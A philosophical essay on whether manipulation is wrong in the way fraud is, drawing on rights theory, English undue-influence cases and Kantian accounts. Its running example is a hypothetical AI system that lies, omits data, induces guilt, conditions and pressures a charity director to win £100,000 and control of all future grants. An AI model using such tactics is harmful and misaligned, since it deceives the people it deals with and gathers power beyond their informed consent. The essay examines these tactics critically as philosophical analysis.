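# Manipulation as a Forbidden Means of Gaining Resources and Influence

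## Influence as a means of gaining money and power

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people do, believe or feel. Philosophers usually explain it by contrasting it with rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by offering reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which works by threats. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) illustrates the contrast with Valerie, who has money that other people want. Cody tells her to hand it over or die. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both men are open about how they are trying to get her money, and neither is manipulating her.

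Manipulation is easier to illustrate than to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans to do another. Reasoning with her has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten other tactics he could try. He could charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the merits of his option, make her feel guilty for preferring her own (a guilt trip), or put her in a mood that makes his look better than it is. He could convince her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), make her feel bad about herself and present his option as the cure, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He could also let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses (emotional blackmail), or play on something she fears about her plan.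 The entry notes that not everyone will count all ten as manipulation, and that the answer can depend on the details. For example, if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

People use such tactics to get money, votes, jobs and control over decisions. Most moral views allow people to pursue these things, but not by force or fraud. It is less clear whether manipulation should also be forbidden, and the answer matters more now that AI systems can conduct the conversations in which people give these things away.

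### Constraints on means

A rule against fraud lets people seek money but forbids one way of getting it. A fundraiser may ask for a donation, for example, but not lie to get it. Such a rule is a constraint on means, which forbids certain ways of pursuing a goal, even a good one. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* gives lying, torture and killing the innocent as the usual examples. Deontology is the family of moral theories that treat such rules as fundamental. Its main rival is consequentialism, which in its simplest form holds that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. A simple consequentialist would say that a lie that raises money for a hospital is right if no alternative would do more good, while a deontologist would say that its good results may not be enough to justify it.

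A moral constraint can forbid an act even when the act would prevent more violations of the same kind. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Thomson describes a villain who will kill five people unless a bystander kills Charles. She agrees with the political philosopher Robert Nozick that the bystander may not kill Charles, even though five breaches of a right are worse than one if each breach counts as bad in itself. Similarly, a fundraiser who learns that a rival is about to lie to five donors is still not permitted to lie to one donor to prevent those lies. Each person has a duty not to lie, which differs from a shared duty to keep the number of lies down.

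Critics find this paradoxical, because if breaches are so bad, it seems odd to insist on a rule that sometimes leads to more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) treats this puzzle as one of the most prominent weaknesses of deontological theories. But people who reject deontology can still accept similar rules, including a constraint against fraud. Rule consequentialists, for example, judge an act by the code of rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and a code that let people lie whenever they expected good results would probably do badly.

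Some deontologists ground constraints in the agent's duty to keep her own conduct free of certain evils, while others ground them in the victim's right not to be treated in certain ways. The difference matters for any comparison with fraud, because the victim of a fraud has a complaint of her own about what someone did to her.

### Rights, and what it takes to break one

The right behind such a complaint is called a claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses the standard example of an employee whose contract gives her a claim to her pay, which means that her employer owes her a duty to pay it. If he keeps the money, he wrongs her in particular, and she can ask for an apology and compensation. Not every duty is owed to a particular person. A rich man who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly, yet no specific hungry person can say that he broke a duty to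 her. Someone can therefore accept that manipulation is wrong while denying that it violates the target's rights.

Acting against a right is not always wrong. Thomson distinguishes between "infringe" and "violate", which are synonyms in ordinary speech. Someone infringes a right by doing what its holder has a right that they not do, and violates it if they also act wrongly in doing so. For example, a starving man who eats a pie cooling on a windowsill because he has no other way to stay alive infringes the owner's property right but arguably does not violate it. Someone who eats the pie as a joke violates the right.

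Thomson gives a reason to think that the starving man infringed the owner's right, rather than that the right never covered pies that starving people need. In a similar case, people break into a locked box to get medicine for a dying child, and Thomson holds that they must at least offer to pay for the box and the drug. That obligation would be hard to explain if the owner had no right in the matter. Thomson also thinks that some rights are more stringent than others, so the child's need overrides the owner's right over the box but would not override the owner's right not to be killed.

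Related labels apply to acts. An act is *absolutely* wrong if it is wrong whatever the stakes. Kant thought lying was absolutely wrong, even to prevent a murder. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh that one. For example, it is right to break a lunch date to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, but the promise is still a reason to keep the date, and the driver should keep it if an ambulance would do just as well. An act is *presumptively* wrong if it is wrong unless special circumstances remove the wrongness altogether. Misleading people is usually wrong, but there is no moral reason against a footballer feinting left and running right to get past a defender.

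Writers use the phrase "prima facie wrong" in different senses, which causes confusion. In W. D. Ross's list of prima facie duties, "prima facie" means pro tanto, and McNaughton and Rawling replace the term for that reason. In the encyclopedia entry on manipulation, it means presumptive. Todd uses "prima facie wrong" for acts that are permissible only if the agent has an excuse or a justification. Philosophers disagree about which label fits manipulation, and some of the disagreement disappears once the labels are distinguished.

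### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong

Any theory of manipulation has to say which influences count as manipulation and why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. They are separate, but an answer to one limits the answers available to the other. If someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is absolutely wrong, she must conclude that it is wrong for a man to wear cologne on a date. To avoid that conclusion, she has to change either the definition or the moral judgment. There may be no adequate definition. Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), reviews the main attempts and finds difficulties in all of them.

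The philosopher Allen Wood argued in 2014 against defining manipulation as "wrongful influence", which would make it wrong automatically. He compared this to "murder", taken to mean wrongful homicide. Nobody can use the fact that a killing was murder as evidence that it was wrong, because one has to decide that it was wrong before calling it murder. Wood thinks that moral argument should point to objective facts that give reasons to condemn or approve, and that "manipulation" is more useful as a name for such facts. In *Exploitation* (1995), he had similarly described exploitation as making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and denied that it is wrong by definition.

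Suppose a charity's trustees complain that an AI system manipulated their director. If "manipulated" means wrongfully influenced, the trustees have stated a conclusion, and anyone who disagrees will reply that it was not manipulation. If it means, for example, influenced through a false belief, someone could check their allegation against the messages. The drawback of Wood's approach is that some manipulation may turn out to be harmless or even justified, which sounds odd to many people.

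It is also hard to keep moral judgment out of the definition completely. In discussing cologne, Todd assumes that a good account should exclude morally unproblematic influences, so moral judgment already helps to test the definition. Wood's argument is compatible with this, since it applies only to definitions that include wrongness. A definition may still pick out a feature that people have independent reason to object to. In the main families of accounts, that feature is using a person's agency as a mere means (Kantian accounts), going around or impairing the person's reasoning (bypass accounts), or leading the person into a mistake (trickery accounts).

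### Six versions of one case

These accounts are easier to compare using a single example. An AI system runs a reading programme in ten schools of equal size. Pupils in three of the schools gained eight months of reading age and pupils in the other seven gained nothing, so the average gain is a little under two and a half months. The system's goal is to get the director of a charity to release £100,000 to the programme and then let the system decide all of the charity's future grants. She has the authority to agree to both requests, and in every version of the example she does. The programme does some good, so the comparison does not depend on the goal being a bad one. Whether software can have intentions in a full sense is disputed, so "goal" here means only the outcome toward which the system selects its messages.

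1. *False Figures.* The system tells the director that pupils gained eight months on average. It has the records, and the statement is a lie.
2. *Selected Truths.* The system describes the three successful schools in detail, with test scores and letters from the head teachers, and leaves out the other seven. Every sentence is true. She comes away thinking that the programme works nearly everywhere, as the system predicted she would.
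3. *Guilt.* The figures are complete and honest. But the director once turned down a school that later closed its library, and the system keeps steering the conversation back to those children. Its own files show that her refusal was sound and that the library closed for other reasons. She feels guilty all the same, and approving the requests feels like making amends.
4. *Conditioning.* For months the system sends small, routine requests. When she approves one quickly, a warm message or a pupil's drawing follows, on a schedule that the system has tuned to her. When she delays or asks questions, nothing comes. By the time the large requests arrive, she approves what it sends almost without reading it.
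5. *Open Pressure.* The system asks every day, by email and by phone. It says exactly what it is after and that it will go on asking. It tells no lies and makes no threats. She gives in to get some peace.
6. *Tested Arguments.* The system states its aim and gives her the full results, including the seven schools where nothing changed, together with true and relevant reasons for agreeing. It wrote thousands of drafts of this message and sent the one that, by its predictions, had the best chance of persuading this particular director. The case leaves open whether she knows about the other drafts.

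Guilt and Open Pressure come almost unchanged from Irving's list, and Selected Truths is a more careful form of his exaggeration. False Figures is the benchmark because it is closest to ordinary fraud, in which one person deceives another to get something from her. But it may not be the clearest case of *manipulation*. Todd discusses a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he earns a dollar for each car that arrives there. Todd suspects the travellers would say that he had duped them, but probably not that he had manipulated them.

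In Tested Arguments, the system gives reasons, as Irving did before he turned to tactics, but it found them in a different way. The encyclopedia entry on manipulation raises a milder version of this worry about nudges, small changes to how a choice appears that steer people without forcing them. Even a nudge that consists only of accurate information, such as a nutrition label, might manipulate people through the choice of what information to present.

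The two requests also differ in what the director gives away. The £100,000 is property. Ownership includes a claim that others not use the property and the ability to transfer it to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights calls this kind of ability a power, because using it changes people's rights and duties. The charity owns the money, and the director exercises the charity's power to transfer it. If the payment should never have happened, the loss has a definite size and the recipient can pay it back.

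The second thing the system gains is authority, which is a form of power. Once the system has it, it decides what other people receive, including applicants who never communicated with it. The director can presumably take the authority back, but she has to see a reason to, and in some of the six versions the system has been manipulating her judgment.

The money belongs to the charity, so any complaint about the money should come from the charity. If the system also wronged the director by the way it got her to agree, she has a separate complaint, which repaying the £100,000 would not resolve.

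## What makes fraud a violation of rights

A thief takes money without asking, but in False Figures the director approves the payment herself, knowing how much it is and where it will go. Most people would still say that the charity can demand its money back, but it is not easy to explain why her approval doesn't entitle the recipient to keep it. The explanation is relevant to manipulation because people who give in to manipulation also agree to what the manipulator wants.

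### The elements of fraud

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who sues for fraud usually has to prove five things. All five are present in False Figures, at least with regard to the money.

1. *A false statement of material fact.* The system lies about the average gain in reading age. A fact is material if it makes a difference to the deal. Ferguson (2018), in *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?*, expresses this as a condition that the victim would not have agreed to the same terms, or would not have agreed at all, if she had known the truth.
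2. *Knowledge or recklessness.* The speaker knows that the statement is false, or does not care whether it is true. The system has the records, though it is a further question what "knowing" means for software.
3. *Intent to induce reliance.* The speaker wants the listener to act on the statement. The system chose this figure to get the director's approval.
4. *Reliance.* The director approves the payment because she believes the figure. If she had already decided to approve it before the message arrived, the lie would still be wrong, but the charity could not sue over it.
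5. *Loss.* The charity pays £100,000 for a programme that does much less than it thought.

Loss is harder to show for the system's other request. If the system chooses grants as well as the director would have, the charity has lost control of its grants but perhaps no money.

### Fraud as theft

One explanation is that fraud violates rights because it is a kind of theft. Property changes hands rightfully only if the owner consents, and she can consent on a condition. If the condition fails, she has not consented, and anyone who keeps the property keeps what still belongs to her.

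In Mises Wire's *The Problem with "Fraud"*, the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella gives the example of Karen, who pays Ethan $20 for a bucket of apples that he knows are rotten. She gave him the $20 on the condition that he was not knowingly passing off rotten apples as good ones. He broke that condition, so he has her money without her consent, which makes him a thief. The economist Murray Rothbard had earlier called fraud "implicit theft". In an example from his *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), a seller hands over a package that he says contains a radio, but the buyer, who agreed to exchange his money for a radio, gets only scrap metal. Similarly, the director agreed to fund a programme that adds eight months to pupils' reading age, and no such programme exists.

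It is hard to say which conditions come with a transfer. Karen probably never mentioned rotten apples. If every fact that would have changed her mind counted as a condition, she could also take her money back on learning that a nearby stall charged half the price. Kinsella avoids this by making the condition that Ethan does not knowingly engage in "fraudulent" activities, but no one can apply that condition without already knowing which activities are fraudulent.

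Owners can set other conditions too. The director could write into the grant agreement that the charity pays only if nobody used guilt to get her approval. In Guilt, the system would then hold money it had no right to. So the theft argument can cover manipulation when an owner has ruled it out in advance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further and likens manipulation itself to theft. But the theft argument lacks a reason to read "no lies" into every transfer but not "no guilt trips".

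Rothbard's version also covers some honest sellers. A shopkeeper who believes the package contains a radio has still not delivered one and owes the buyer a refund. This result is sensible, but it means the theft argument explains the refund better than it explains what is wrong with lying.

Courts also don't usually treat fraud as theft in the strict sense. In English law, a buyer who gets goods by lying generally owns them until the seller cancels the sale. If he resells them before then, an innocent buyer can keep them. Lies about identity can be an exception. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a case in McKendrick's contract law textbook, a man named Blenkarn posed as a respectable company, ordered handkerchiefs from a firm, and resold them. The House of Lords held that the firm had never made a contract with Blenkarn. He therefore never owned the handkerchiefs and couldn't pass on ownership,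 so the innocent buyers had to pay the firm for them. A lie about reading scores is more like the ordinary case. The money probably did become the recipient's, but the charity can undo the transfer.

### Why libertarians disagree about fraud

Libertarians especially need the theft argument. They believe that people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, and that the state may use force only to protect those rights. They allow many other ways of taking advantage of people, such as charging a desperate customer an exorbitant price, but they want to forbid fraud. Nozick, for example, listed fraud with force and theft as things a minimal state should protect people against. Libertarians therefore have to explain what fraud has in common with theft that a hard bargain does not.

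Child (1994), in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?*, argues that it cannot. His test case is Jack, from the nursery story, who swaps his cow for three supposedly magic beans. Child assumes that Jack is a competent adult. Nobody forced or threatened him, or took the cow while he slept. The con men made an offer, and he had the opportunity to doubt their story before he accepted. Libertarians hold competent adults responsible for looking after their own interests, and for Child this includes judging whether other people are telling them the truth. Kant took a similar view of many lies, since listeners are free not to believe them.

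Child contrasts fraud, which works through the victim's ability to make decisions, with force and theft by stealth, which circumvent it. By this test, Conditioning may be closer to theft than False Figures is, because the director has almost stopped thinking about what she approves. But an influence can work through someone's decision and still violate her rights, as when a mugger says "your money or your life." Child accepts this, and explains that the mugger violates a separate right against threats of force. His case therefore depends on his claim that libertarians recognise no right against being lied to.

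Child thinks that if libertarians added a rule against fraud, they would have no principled way to limit it. Sellers almost always lie, at least early on, when a customer asks for their lowest price, and this is not fraud. Lies in politics can do more harm than lies about products. And if misinformed consent does not count, perhaps people should be able to cancel deals that they made by innocent mistake or out of desperation. Ferguson replies that mistakes and desperation involve no deceit, so a rule against fraud need not cover them. But he agrees that libertarians could not accept a general ban on deceit, because the state would then have to police everyday conversation.

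Ferguson also considers whether a buyer could protect herself by contract, paying in the same deal for the car and for true information about it. But the seller could lie to get her to accept that clause too, and a further clause against lying about the first would have the same problem. This regress is a good objection to relying on promises of honesty. It seems less damaging to Kinsella's argument, because Karen's condition depends on the state of the apples and what Ethan knows about them, not on any further promise from him.

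Ferguson's own solution is to look outside libertarianism. Most libertarians, he says, treat their view as a theory of justice, not the whole of morality, so they can believe that lying is morally wrong even though it violates no libertarian right. He proposes that consent is invalid when someone obtains it through an act that is wrong according to a complete moral theory. On this view, a seller who lies about a car has no just claim to the buyer's money.

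This proposal could easily cover manipulation, and Ferguson himself notes that it might cover agreements made under duress. But it requires showing that manipulation is wrong before concluding that manipulation invalidates consent, so it would be circular to argue that manipulation is wrong *because* it invalidates consent.

The proposal is also too broad as it stands. Suppose a car dealer steals an expensive suit and wears it to work, and a customer is so impressed that she buys a car. He got her consent partly through a theft. The theft wronged the tailor, but her purchase still seems valid. To undo the sale, she would need to show that the dealer wronged *her* in getting her consent, as he would have done by lying about the car.

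### Half-truths and undue influence

Selected Truths contains no false statement, so whether the system committed fraud depends on the standard. What Child calls a weak fraud standard forbids sellers to explicitly misrepresent material facts. A strong standard also forbids them to imply material falsehoods or to omit material facts to deceive. The system meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because it left out the seven unsuccessful schools to mislead the director. Child reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has long counted both implied falsehoods and omissions of material fact as deceptive advertising.

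Child objects that the strong standard forces sellers to work for their customers without having agreed to, by making them provide information. This is a reasonable complaint about a general duty to volunteer information, but it has less force against a rule forbidding half-truths. A landlord who advertises a building as fully let, knowing that every tenant has given notice, could have said nothing about the tenants. Likewise, the system did not have to describe any schools. Once it described the three successes as if they were typical, leaving out the other facts made its message misleading.

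Courts also undo transfers where nobody said anything false. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift because of the recipient's hold over the giver. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887). Allen (2022) recounts the facts in a chapter also titled *Allcard v Skinner*. In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood in London that helped the poor. She joined in 1870, took a vow of poverty, and over several years gave the head of the sisterhood large sums of money and railway stock she had inherited from her father. Members had to obey the head and could not seek outside advice without her consent. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued in 1885.

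The judges found no fraud and no excessive pressure, and the head had not used the gifts for personal gain. They still held that equity, the branch of English law that deals with such cases, would not let someone with such strong religious influence benefit from gifts like these. To keep them, the head had to show that Miss Allcard had been free to get outside advice and decide for herself. Miss Allcard still lost, because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long to ask for her property back.

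A more recent claim succeeded in the Court of Appeal, in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002). Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in poor health whose neighbour, Susan Osborn, looked after him. In 1999 he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. He had raised the idea of a gift several times before, and she had never asked for one. The investments came to £297,005, about 92% of his liquid assets. Nobody told him the total or warned him that selling would create a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had only about £27,000 left in cash. He died that November, and a cousin sued.

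The trial judge decided that Mr Pritler had made the gift of his own free will. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had intended it, but cancelled it because he had not given it "full, free and informed thought". Mrs Osborn lied to the family's solicitors only after Mr Pritler's death, so her lies had not produced the gift. One of the judges quoted Lord Eldon's 1807 ruling that the question was not whether the giver knew what she was doing, but "how the intention was produced". Most people who object to manipulation are also concerned with how the intention was produced.

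English courts presume undue influence when one person trusted another with her affairs and then entered into a transaction that calls for explanation. If a human fundraiser had sent the messages in Guilt or Conditioning, the director might have come to trust him in this way, and handing him control of all future grants would certainly call for explanation. In Open Pressure, the director is unlikely to trust someone whose calls she dreads, so she would probably have to prove that he put improper pressure on her.

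It is less clear whether the recipient in these cases has wronged anyone. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said that the court was acting on public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient had done anything wrongful. The *Hammond* court agreed, holding that it would have set the gift aside even if the recipient's conduct had been blameless. But in a 2001 case, Lord Nicholls treated the presumption as evidence that the recipient had abused her influence, unless she could show otherwise. On Cotton's view, a court can find that consent was defective without finding that anybody violated a right.

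### Four marks of a wrong like fraud

The clearest cases of fraud have four features, which can serve as tests for manipulation:

- *A particular person has been wronged.* Someone has acted against one of her claim-rights.
- *Her consent is vitiated.* She agreed, but her agreement lacks its usual power to make the transfer or the act permissible.
- *The wrongdoer owes something back.* An apology is not enough if he is still holding her money.
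- *Enforcement is justified.* Other people, usually courts, may make the wrongdoer return what he took, whether or not he is willing.

False Figures has all four. Other cases have only some, which is a reason to check for each of the four separately. On Cotton's view of undue influence, for example, the recipient has to return the gift even if she wronged nobody.

Ferguson describes a case in which someone has a complaint but there is nothing to return. A friend invites a woman who hates surprises to a "quiet dinner" that is really a surprise party. The party ruins her birthday, and she would have stayed at home if she had known. Ferguson says that the lie made her consent invalid and that she has a moral complaint against her friend. He does not say that she should be able to sue, that the friend committed a crime, or that the state should have stopped the party. The Atlas Society's *Understanding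 Force and Fraud* (2010) denies that a surprise party is fraud, because the deceiver intends no harm. But the friend knew that she disliked surprises, and good intentions do not seem to cancel her complaint, though they do make it hard to see what a court could usefully order.

The Atlas Society also limits fraud to deception that gets goods or services from the deceived person. Maliciously giving a motorist false directions is therefore not fraud, since the liar gets nothing from the motorist. Todd's man at the fork in the road also commits no fraud under this definition if someone in Minsk pays him his dollar for each car. Both men wrong the travellers, but neither has anything of theirs to return.

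Whether someone has been wronged is also separate from whether anyone may enforce her rights. Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, notes that philosophers use the word "justice" both for duties that others may enforce and for duties owed to individuals. A duty can be one kind without being the other. A person who breaks a promise to visit a friend has wronged the friend, but nobody may force him to visit.

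Even for fraud, people disagree about how much enforcement is justified. The Cato Institute's *Should Governments Criminalize Fraud?* argues that the state should enforce contracts but should not make fraud a crime. Rothbard would go much further, requiring a thief to return what he took and then pay the same amount again, so that he loses as much as he took from his victim. Since Rothbard regards fraud as theft, whoever was responsible for False Figures would owe the charity at least £200,000. To compare fraud with manipulation, we need only ask whether a court could rightly order the £100,000 returned.

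### Authority, votes and trust

People use manipulation to get more than money, and the theft argument barely applies to the rest. In *Why Property Rights Are Absolute, but Contracts Are Not*, a book chapter reprinted in Mises Wire, Rothbard argues that only things people can give away or sell can be stolen. Promises and expectations are states of mind, so nobody can own them. People cannot give away control of their own will either, so a man who agrees to obey a company for life may leave whenever he likes, although he must return any money the company paid him for his future obedience. Rothbard even denies that a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot violates anyone's rights, because each listener decides what to do. If he is right, someone who talks a director into trusting him has not committed theft.

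But fraud-like wrongs do not always involve property. Ferguson points out that people also lie to get consent to sex, medical trials and work. A patient who joins a trial because a researcher lied about the risks has at least as serious a complaint as someone who bought a bad car. Libertarians can reply that she owns her body, but she did not transfer ownership of it to the researcher. She gave him permission to do things he would otherwise have had no right to do, and his lie made that permission invalid.

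When the director delegates authority over the charity's grants to the system, she permits it to do something that it could not rightly do before. If she does so because of the false figures, her permission is defective in the same way as the patient's. The charity can then take the authority back, with a court's help if necessary.

The charity cannot always undo what the system did with the authority. Schools that received grants in good faith may have spent them, and they are in a similar position to buyers who paid for goods without knowing about a fraud. Other schools may have lost grants that the director would have given them, though nobody deceived them. The system's operator could owe the charity a full account of its decisions, and perhaps compensation for bad ones, but this is much harder to work out than a refund of £100,000.

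Votes fit the comparison less well. A candidate who lies to a voter to get her vote seems to wrong her in particular, much as a dishonest seller wrongs a buyer. But her vote counts whatever her reasons for casting it, and the candidate cannot hand it back. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can be sure how many votes the lie changed. Punishing false campaign claims is also more dangerous than settling a dispute over a car, since officials would be judging the government's opponents. A lie about the date of the election, however, can keep someone from voting at all, and the state can forbid it without ruling on anyone's politics.

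Trust is the hardest of the three to fit because it is an attitude, and a person can trust an adviser for years without permitting him to do anything. If he won her trust by lying, he has wronged her and owes her the truth. But there is no agreement to cancel until she acts on that trust, for example by making him a gift or letting him run her affairs.

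## Kantian accounts: treating a person as a mere means

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant's explanation of why deceiving people is wrong does not depend on property, so it might also cover manipulation.

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives several versions of his supreme principle of morality. One, the Formula of Humanity, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is roughly the ability to set goals and reason about how to pursue them. The details are disputed, and Dean writes in an essay on the formula that it is surprisingly unclear exactly what people must treat as an end and what doing so involves.

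The word "merely" matters, since using a person as a means is not always wrong. A passenger does nothing wrong by using a taxi driver to get home, because the driver knows what the passenger wants and can turn down the job.

### The lender who cannot agree

Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who needs money and knows that he will never repay it. He also knows that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to pay it back, so he promises. The argument against him has four steps:

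1. The borrower's plan depends on the lender's decision to hand over the money.
2. The lender decides to do so because he believes he will get it back.
3. If he knew the plan, he would not believe this, and there would be no loan. He might still hand over the money out of pity, but that would be a gift.
4. So the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing to him. He cannot share the borrower's goal either, since he does not know what it is.

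The problem is that the lender never gets to say yes or no to the real plan. The fact that the lender would say no doesn't fully explain the problem, since people often turn down honest requests for money, and it is not wrong to ask.

Earlier in the *Groundwork*, Kant tests the same promise by imagining that everyone short of money made promises they did not intend to keep. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get money by making them. This may show that the promise is wrong. But the Formula of Humanity is more useful for a comparison with fraud because, unlike this test, it identifies the person whom the borrower wrongs.

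### Possible consent

In the 1980s Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard developed Kant's argument into a more general test. O'Neill's *Between Consenting Adults* (1985) argues that actual consent is not enough, because people often consent to things they misunderstand. A test based on what a fully rational person would consent to, however, can override what the actual person wants. O'Neill therefore asks whether the other person is able to consent or refuse. Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) gives two conditions for this ability. The person must know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion takes away.

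False Figures fails this test for the same reason as the false promise. The director could not have agreed to be persuaded by a figure she knew was false, even though she might have funded the programme if she had known the true average. Selected Truths fails too, because leaving out the seven unsuccessful schools works only while she does not know about them.

Kant's lender could not share the borrower's goal of keeping the money, but the director probably does want to pay for children to read better. Kant's argument therefore applies to her only if we look at the system's more immediate aim, which is to get her approval through a false belief. She cannot share that aim while she holds the belief.

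Guilt is harder to judge. People can often tell when someone is trying to make them feel guilty, and the attempt may work anyway. If the system has hidden its files on the library from the director, its method depends on her ignorance, and the case is close to deception. If it has shown her the files and she still feels guilty, she knows what is going on and can refuse, so the system seems to pass.

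Conditioning, too, might still work if the director knew about it. Many gamblers know that slot machines are designed to keep them playing, and they play anyway. Conditioning may therefore pass if the test is whether knowing about the method would stop it from working, but it fails if the director must have had a chance to refuse, because nobody told her that the system was training her. O'Neill's version supports the stricter reading.

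In Open Pressure the director knows everything. She can refuse to pay, although she may not be able to stop the daily calls. If she can block the number, she seems to meet both of Korsgaard's conditions, and so the system has not treated her merely as a means. A Kantian could reply that nagging is disrespectful in some other way, or that it is not manipulation, though many people would call it manipulative.

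The test may also rule out too much. A poker player cannot consent to a particular bluff as it happens, because a bluff she knew about would not fool her. The natural reply is that she agreed to bluffing when she agreed to play poker. But there are limits to how much deception people can agree to in advance. Korsgaard considers a patient who tells her doctor not to reveal that she is dying, even if she later asks. If she does ask, she cannot be sure that the answer is true. Similarly, a director who had agreed to let a system lie to her about its results would have little reason to read its reports.

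### Reasons as levers

The philosopher Claudia Mills's *Politics and Manipulation* (1995) focuses on the manipulator's attitude rather than on whether the other person is in a position to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as writing that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ..." A bad reason suits him as well as a good one if it gets the result he wants. Thomas Hill finds a similar idea in Kant's discussion of respect, that people should reason with others instead of manipulating them by nonrational techniques.

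Mills's description fits the AI system well. In False Figures, the system would have sent the true average if that had seemed more likely to work. In Guilt, it brings up the library only because of the effect on the director.

But a bad attitude does not by itself wrong the listener. Imagine a surgeon who wants to fill her operating list. She tells a patient, accurately, that he will probably go blind without an operation, and she mentions it only because she knows it will persuade him. Her motive is not admirable, but he has received a true and important reason and has little to complain about. (Tested Arguments raises a similar problem.)

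Hill's contrast between reasoning and nonrational techniques can also be drawn too strictly. The encyclopedia entry warns that Kant had a very intellectual idea of rational agency, and that an account of manipulation tied too closely to it could rule out every appeal to emotion. That would be a mistake, since a photograph of a flooded village may move donors to give, and their sympathy is appropriate if the village really is flooded.

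### Renzo's argument

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) gives a more precise Kantian account. He had outlined the same view of what manipulation is in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people decide what to do, they are trying to do what they have reason to do, and ideally to do it for the right reasons.
2. A manipulator intentionally makes someone fall short of this. He may lead her to do something she has reason not to do, for example by playing on a colleague's insecurity so that she opposes an anti-discrimination policy. Or he may lead her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, by persuading her to support the policy only because it will impress her boss.
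3. He does this by using her ability to reason, not by disabling it. A blow to the head would also stop her from acting on her reasons, but it would not be manipulation. Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence, and his friends decide for themselves to paint it.
4. The manipulator has therefore made her own reasoning serve his ends, by turning it against the purpose for which she uses it.
5. The ability to reason about what to do is central to what Kant calls humanity. To use it in this way is to treat her humanity merely as a means.

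Renzo thinks manipulation is so insidious because the harder the victim tries to act on her reasons, the more she fails. In Selected Truths, for example, a careful director reads all the test scores and the letters from head teachers, and the more weight she gives them, the surer she becomes that the programme works. She might not have been misled if she had been careless.

The account also allows for emotion, since sympathy for people whose village has flooded helps donors respond to a real reason. The director's guilt about the library has the opposite effect, because she did nothing wrong.

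In his 2021 paper, Renzo compares three things people do in war. Someone who puts civilians in front of soldiers gives the enemy a new and real reason not to shoot. Someone who brainwashes a child soldier implants new values in a way that bypasses the child's ability to decide. Someone who plants false information misleads the enemy about the reasons they already have. Renzo doubts that these are all the same kind of thing, and his account in that paper covers only cases like the third.

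Open Pressure has something in common with the use of human shields, since the system has given the director a new and real reason to approve, which is that the calls will stop. Renzo could answer that peace and quiet is the wrong reason to spend a charity's money. This seems right, but it depends on the director's job. If the money were her own, paying for some peace might be sensible. In Conditioning, the director hardly reasons by the end, so the system has less reasoning to exploit.

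Paternalistic manipulation, which is meant to benefit the person manipulated, raises a different problem. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. It is hard to see how he has used her for his own ends. Renzo replies that Irving is still imposing an end of his own, that Tonya achieve her goal. He makes her happiness his end without treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

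The Kantian account captures what is troubling about such cases. But anyone who acts deliberately, even an honest adviser, pursues an end of his own in a broad sense. Irving differs from the honest adviser because he interferes with Tonya's reasoning, and most of the argument depends on that difference. His manipulation may also be only pro tanto wrong, and justified if nothing else would keep her from going back.

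### Does manipulation take away autonomy?

Kantians often describe the wrong of manipulation in terms of autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, name Korsgaard, Hill and O'Neill among the contemporary Kantians who object to deception on these grounds. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) presents a similar Kantian case that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong because they deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with autonomy.

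Buss points out that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that the manipulator usually depends on it. Three versions of a story in Renzo's 2021 paper support this point. In each, Bianca has strong evidence that Clint, who is in fact innocent, is about to set off a bomb, and she reasonably concludes that she must kill him. In the first version, Al, who dislikes Clint, deliberately misled her. In the second, odd lighting created an optical illusion. In the third, Al made an honest mistake and passed it on to her. Bianca reasons equally well each time, so if an optical illusion does not take away her autonomy, it is hard to see why Al's deception would.

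One reply is that false beliefs do reduce a person's autonomy, by making her less able to achieve her chosen ends. That may be true, but the illusion reduces Bianca's autonomy just as much, and nobody has used it to wrong her.

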